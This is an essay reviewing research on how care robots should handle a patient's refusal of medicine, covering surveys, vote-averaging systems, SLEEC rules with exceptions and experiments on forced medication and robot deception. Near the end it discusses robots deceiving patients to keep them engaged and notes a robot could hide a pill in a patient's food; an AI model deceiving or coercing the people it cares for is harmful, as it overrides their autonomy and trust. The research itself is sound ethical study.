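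Savulescu and colleagues oppose individual settings for driverless cars. In an earlier survey by the Moral Machine group, 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives, but participants were more willing to buy one that protected its own passengers. If everybody chose for themselves, the roads could be more dangerous for all. This objection is much weaker for a care robot, because Annie's privacy settings mainly affect Annie, but it still applies when her refusal endangers other people. It also matters who counts as the user, because a setting that Annie's son chose for her may not protect her autonomy the way one she chose while well does.

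By 2020, Vanderelst and Willems were recommending more detailed questions instead, hoping to find actions that people do agree on. Respondents who disagree about texting the doctor might all accept it after a third missed dose, or if Annie had consented in advance. But each added detail multiplies the number of questions. Specifying whether Annie is competent and whether she consented beforehand would turn the survey's 96 action-condition pairs into 384.

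Voting would produce a decision regardless. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine. They describe each option by a list of features x, such as the number and ages of the victims, and learn from each voter's choices a list of weights β for those features. The system then averages the weights over all N voters,

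average β = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

and picks the option with the highest value of (average β) · x. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, under their statistical model of preferences, this option is also a winner, or tied for first, under most common voting rules. They would use the system only when legal constraints have not settled the matter.

Ariel Procaccia, one of the system's designers, defended it in the online magazine The Outline, saying that democracy works overall even though people sometimes make decisions others disagree with. A system like this would settle what Annie's robot does about migraine, but it would treat a bare majority much like a near-unanimous one, which Vanderelst and Willems were trying to avoid. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* examines whether averaging is also unfair to minorities and open to manipulation by voters. To illustrate both problems,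 suppose 70 of 100 voters value texting the doctor at +1 compared with keeping quiet, and the other 30 value it at −2. The average is +0.1, so the robot texts everyone's doctor, including the doctors of the 30 who strongly object. If those 30 exaggerate and answer −3, the average falls to −0.2 and the robot keeps quiet for everyone.

Tuning seems the best of the three options for disagreements about privacy in mild cases, because it lets people with different values have different robots. It is much less suitable for deciding whether a robot may pressure someone who is seriously ill, since that person may be unable to change the settings.

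### Rules with exceptions

Several research groups now write robot rules in a form that would avoid some of these problems. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, proposed a method called SLEEC, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers start from general principles, connect them to what the robot can do and write simple default rules. They then look for situations in which a default would cause harm and add exceptions. For example, a robot that helps people dress opens the curtains when told to, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. Townsend and colleagues also mention a refusal of medicine as a conflict between autonomy and the prevention of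 harm, though they do not write a rule for it. Such a rule might look like this:

- When the patient refuses her medicine, repeat the request,
- unless she has already refused twice, in which case record the refusal,
- unless the medicine prevents a severe condition, in which case also text her doctor,
- unless she is competent and has asked the robot not to, in which case only record it.

Each exception overrides the lines before it. The rule limits the number of reminders and takes competence into account. Neither is possible when respondents judge actions one at a time.

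Software can then check the rules for mistakes. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a home-care robot that had to call for help if it found its user on the floor, unless the user did not assent. The check showed that the robot would never call for help for an unconscious user, who cannot assent. Under the repaired rule, a lack of assent blocks the call only if the user is responsive, so the robot also needs a way to detect responsiveness. The same kinds of check would catch faults in the five rules for Annie's robot. The rule to take some action in acute schizophrenia is redundant, because a robot that always repeats its request and reports severe cases already complies. The ban on constraining autonomy conflicts with repeating the request if repetition counts as a constraint.

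De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, tested nine such rules in simulation and on a real robot, in a scenario about diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. If a patient wants food outside the prescribed diet, the robot explains why the diet matters and serves the planned meal. If the patient is particularly distressed, or has exercised enough to allow it, the robot brings a different dish that the diet permits, an option that Annie's robot did not have. They record which principles each branch upholds and which it sacrifices, and acknowledge that insisting on the planned meal reduces the patient's autonomy and dignity.

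Borderline conditions such as migraine are still a problem, because an exception for "severe" conditions needs a definition of severe. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, express SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A robot could then treat migraine as severe to degree 0.6, say, instead of as either severe or not severe, but someone would still have to decide what the robot may do at that degree.

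The content of these rules comes mostly from specialists. De Sanctis and colleagues wrote theirs among themselves and revised them after feedback from outside experts. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, compiled a list of values for social robots from 43 publications and had two focus groups of technology ethics experts review it. Townsend and colleagues include members of the public among their sources, and they think the method's legitimacy rests on consultation, even when it doesn't produce agreement. A survey would fit well into this process. Specialists could draft the default and its exceptions, and patients and carers could then judge each branch, including those the specialists thought obvious.

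## Whether other studies support the rules and the method

The five rules are based on one survey of 223 people. Several research teams have since asked other people about similar cases, and their results are relevant to the ban on force, whether robots need separate surveys, and whom a developer should ask.

### Forced medication

*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023) is the closest test of the ban on force. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues asked people to judge either a human or a robot nurse whom a doctor had ordered to medicate an unwilling patient.

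They began by interviewing 30 residents of nine care homes in southern Finland, aged 69 to 97. An anthropologist read each resident a story in which a robot forces a patient to take medicine. The most common reactions were aversion and fear, mainly because the patient had lost control over what happened to them. Many residents focused so much on this that they forgot a robot was involved.

The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some thought force from a human would be even more unnerving, since a human would know what they were doing. Many found a human less frightening because the patient could ask for reasons or appeal to the nurse's empathy. A 73-year-old woman pointed out that a human nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant.

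The four experiments that followed used a story set in 2035. Lena, an experienced nurse or an advanced robot, looks after a hospital patient in involuntary treatment who refuses a medicine. The chief physician has told Lena that the patient must take it. Lena knows, from experience or from a medical database, that the patient could do without it. In one ending Lena forces the patient to take the medicine, and in the other Lena defies the physician and respects the refusal. Each participant read one version and rated ten statements about Lena's conduct from 1 to 7, such as that it was morally right or that it was inhumane.

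People generally rated forced medication lower than respect for the refusal, and lower still when a robot did it. They rated the robot about as highly as the human when it respected the refusal.

| Participants | What else varied | How much lower the robot scored for using force |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors in Espoo | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 members of an online panel | Whether Lena was competent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not |
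| 267 library visitors in Helsinki | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 if the patient lived, 0.70 if not |
| 500 members of an online panel | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | About 0.7 |

Laakasuo and colleagues published two numbers that need correcting. They report a difference of 1.44 for the experiment with the AI doctor, but for that to fit their test statistic (F = 25.34), the ratings would have to be about twice as spread out as in the other three experiments. The figure is almost certainly the sum of the differences under the two kinds of doctor, which would make the average about 0.7. The abstract also gives a total of 2,150 participants for the four experiments, but the samples add up to 1,883. The gap of 267 is exactly the size of the Helsinki sample, so they probably counted it twice. Neither error affects the main finding, which also appeared in a further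 survey of 403 Finnish students when the nurse was described favourably.

This is good support for a ban on force by robots. People disapproved of forced medication even in involuntary treatment, where it is easiest to defend because the law in many countries allows it for some patients. But the story also tells readers that the medicine isn't essential, which makes force harder to defend. Vanderelst and Willems also used only non-fatal conditions, so neither team asked what a robot should do when force would save a life, as with the antibiotic in Pontier and Hoorn's example.

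People preferred a competent human nurse to respect the refusal, but they rated an incompetent one 0.35 points higher for obeying the doctor and using force. They made no such exception for an incompetent robot. The findings therefore support an unconditional rule against force more strongly for robots than for human nurses.

Participants also judged Lena more harshly if the patient died the next day of a sudden illness, although the story drew no connection between the death and her decision. Public support for any of the five rules could likewise fall after a well-publicised death, even if the rule did not cause it. A developer who relies on a survey should expect this and have reasons for the rule other than its popularity.

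Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, adapted the story to a situation much closer to Annie's. Lena looks after a woman at home who has a physical illness but no cognitive problems. The woman refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harms of not taking it. She then says either that she respects the decision or that she does not accept it and the woman will have to take the medicine. She doesn't use force. The 524 participants, mostly Brazilian and Portuguese, rated her from 1 to 7.

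| Rating | Lena respects the refusal | Lena overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Respecting the refusal was again more acceptable, but overriding it verbally still scored above the midpoint of 4. The acceptance scale includes items such as whether Lena is nice, so the midpoint isn't an exact border between right and wrong. Even so, these people were far from outraged by verbal insistence. That fits the rule that the robot should repeat its request, and it counts against reading the rule for mild conditions so strictly that it forbids insistence as a constraint.

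People rated Lena slightly more competent and trustworthy when she overrode the patient, perhaps because she seemed surer of the medicine. Survey questions therefore need careful wording. If a manufacturer asked customers which robot they would trust, it could end up with a more domineering machine than if it asked which robot had behaved acceptably.

Whether Lena stressed benefits or harms made no difference to moral acceptance. Both teams also gave Lena's story only two possible endings. Their results therefore don't help with the decisions that divided Vanderelst and Willems's respondents, such as whether to text the doctor about a minor medicine and whether to switch off the television over a serious one.

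### Whether robots need rules of their own

In 2020, Vanderelst and Willems asked only about a robot, so they could not tell whether people would have answered differently about a human carer. Much work on robot ethics assumes ethical equivalence, meaning that people judge an action the same way whether a robot or a human does it. If this is true, developers can take their rules from the existing norms for human carers, and there is much less reason to survey people about robots.

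Vanderelst and Willems later tested the assumption with other colleagues in six surveys, run from Cincinnati and Hamburg, and found little evidence against it. They concluded that norms for robots can be modelled on norms for people. In 2024 members of the same group reported two more online experiments and a new analysis of the data behind César Hidalgo and colleagues' book *How Humans Judge Machines*. Respondents tended to rate robots' actions as slightly less ethical than the same actions by humans, but the differences depended on the scenario.

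Borrowing human norms would have advantages for Annie. According to Soares and colleagues' summary of the International Council of Nurses' code, nurses should respect a patient's refusal, consider whether an impairment compromises her capacity to decide, and give her the information she needs to choose well. The five rules include no duty to assess capacity or to inform the patient.

But failing to find a difference is only weak evidence that there is none, unless the surveys could have detected a difference that matters. Laakasuo and colleagues did detect one. Judging from their test statistics, people rated forced medication by a robot 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations lower than the same act by a human. That is not a minor difference, so something about the scenario, the measure or the sample must explain why the two research teams reached such different conclusions.

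The measure probably doesn't explain why the two teams' results differ, because Soares and colleagues based their acceptance scale on Laakasuo's. They predicted an overall difference between the human and the robot but found none. Their published averages imply that both scored about 4.54 when Lena overrode the patient. With standard errors of about 0.09, their study would probably have detected a gap as large as any in the Finnish team's experiments.

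Soares and colleagues recruited people through social networks and acquaintances, mainly in Brazil and Portugal, while Laakasuo and colleagues recruited Finnish library visitors and English-speaking online panels. Neither team gave both stories to the same people, so nationality could be part of the explanation. Still, the robot's disadvantage appeared in two languages and both in person and online, so it does not look specific to one group.

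The difference in scenarios is the most likely explanation. In one story Lena physically forces the patient to take the medicine, and in the other she only tells the patient to take it. The Portuguese-language story also says Lena is following an AI system's instructions even when she is human, which might have made the human and robot versions seem more alike. That probably wasn't decisive, because in the Finnish team's last experiment people judged the robot more harshly for using force whether its orders came from a human doctor or an AI.

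*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence for this explanation, from eight experiments with 5,837 participants. People approved less when an AI doctor switched off a comatose patient's life support than when a human doctor did. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept the life support on, and also when a conscious patient asked to die and the doctor carried out the request. So if the lower approval reflected distrust of machines, that distrust did not extend to everything a machine did.

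An experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues on military orders provides another contrast. People blamed a human pilot more than an AI drone for disobeying an order to launch a missile that could harm bystanders.

These results may mean that people hold robots to a stricter standard than humans when a robot does something drastic to a person who has not agreed to it. That would include using force and withdrawing life support from an unconscious patient, but not verbal insistence or a requested death. This interpretation was fitted after the fact, and Laakasuo and colleagues say that no existing theory predicts where the difference will appear. They could partly explain it by people's doubts about an AI doctor's competence and ability to explain itself, which resemble the care-home residents' wish for a nurse who could give reasons.

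It makes sense for a developer to start from the norms for human carers and survey people separately about the most intrusive actions. Those norms allow force in some cases of involuntary treatment, so copying all of them would let robots do something that people are especially reluctant to allow.

The equivalence between robots and nurses also fails for responsibility. In Soares and colleagues' survey, respondents rated the human Lena 4.44 for moral responsibility and the robot 3.30. Two thirds of the Finnish residents blamed the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer for the forced medication. Norms for nurses are based on the assumption that the nurse can answer for the decision, so even where a robot may do exactly what a nurse may do, somebody else has to be named as responsible.

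### Whom to ask

Few respondents to the 2020 survey worked in health care, and most were far younger than Annie. This matters only if patients and carers would have answered differently.

Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues (2023) found a difference of this kind in *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*. They asked 1,273 Americans to imagine living in a nursing home where either a human or a robot looked after them. In one scene the carer helped with personal hygiene, and in the other brought a glass of water and nudged them to drink. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how comfortable they would feel.

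On average, participants were more comfortable with a human (4.39) than with a robot (3.71). The gap was larger for the glass of water (0.78) than for help with hygiene (0.56), the opposite of what Schönmann and colleagues had expected, perhaps because some people find it less embarrassing to be washed by a machine. But among the 114 participants who said they needed nursing care themselves, comfort did not differ significantly between human and robot in either scene.

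Patients' comfort with care robots does not show that they would give robots more freedom, since someone who is happy for a robot to wash her may still object to its texting her doctor. The evidence is also weaker than the survey's size suggests. Only about 57 care-dependent people judged each kind of carer, so a gap of up to about half a point could have gone undetected. Nearly three quarters of them were men, although most of the full sample were women. Some may also have carelessly agreed with every statement, including that they needed care and that they felt comfortable.

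The Finnish interviews suggest a more troubling explanation, which is that dependence may make people resigned. The few residents who needed the most care reacted slightly less strongly to the story of forced medication, and they "supposed they would get used to anything". If so, a survey of dependent people could produce rules that protect them less. Their answers about what good care feels like should carry great weight, but their tolerance of an intrusion is a poor reason to permit it.

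In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed videos of four kinds of robot to 298 people with experience in health care, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. The robots delivered supplies, helped patients into bed, measured vital signs or helped patients walk. On average, participants rated how ethical the robots' behaviour was between 5.8 and 6.5 out of 7. In written answers, they welcomed the prospect of lighter workloads and more independence for patients, but they worried about reliability and lost jobs and wanted humans to supervise the robots.

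These ratings are encouraging for manufacturers but nearly useless for choosing rules, because none of the robots faced a patient who refused. People who approve of a robot that fetches medicine can still disagree about what it should do when the patient won't take it. The wish for human supervision is more useful, since it suggests that health workers would want the robot to pass difficult refusals to a person.

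The study also shows that recruiting relevant respondents need not be expensive. Londoño and colleagues recruited health workers through an online panel and paid each of them £10.23, or about £3,050 in total before fees. The payment per person is many times what Vanderelst and Willems expected to pay per answer, but the total is trivial compared with the cost of developing a robot. Very old or ill people are harder to include. Laakasuo and colleagues interviewed care-home residents partly because they thought that making residents fill in long questionnaires would be impractical and unethical. For these patients, a developer would probably have to replace the 96 action-condition pairs with a conversation about a few cases.

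The videos included TUG, the delivery robot that staff had loved on one hospital ward and kicked on another. American participants gave robots of this kind an average overall rating of 5.8 out of 7, and those in Mexico and Chile gave them 6.2. The contrast between these ratings and the divided opinions of the hospital staff does not fit well with Vanderelst and Willems's prediction that people would agree more about a real robot. Experience with a robot corrects mistaken ideas about it but can also give people new things to disagree about. A proper test would compare how much people agree about the same actions before and after they have lived or worked with the robot.

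The remaining candidates are ethicists, whose judgement the Andersons preferred to the public's. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) put the same two situations to 100 lay people and 22 ethics experts. In one, an older adult learning to sort pills makes mistakes and gets frustrated, and the question is whether it is acceptable to deceive the person to keep them engaged. In the other, a child keeps losing a board game, and the deception is letting the child win.

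Lay people were significantly more opposed to deception over the pills, when the older adult had sorted half of them wrongly, than to deception over the game, when the child had lost five times in a row. The experts' answers showed the same pattern under four of the five ethical theories that Chen and colleagues asked them to apply, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. The exception was a theory of social justice, but there were so few experts that this result may be due to chance.

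This suggests that lay people and ethical theories can respond to risk in similar ways, which is mildly reassuring for a method that relies on the public. It does not show that lay people and experts agree on what a robot may do, because the experts applied theories assigned to them instead of giving their own opinions, and the statistical tests compared the two situations within each group, not the groups with each other. The pill-sorting case also points to an omission in Annie's survey. Neither list of actions included tricking her into taking the medicine, so a robot could follow all five rules and still hide the pill in her food.
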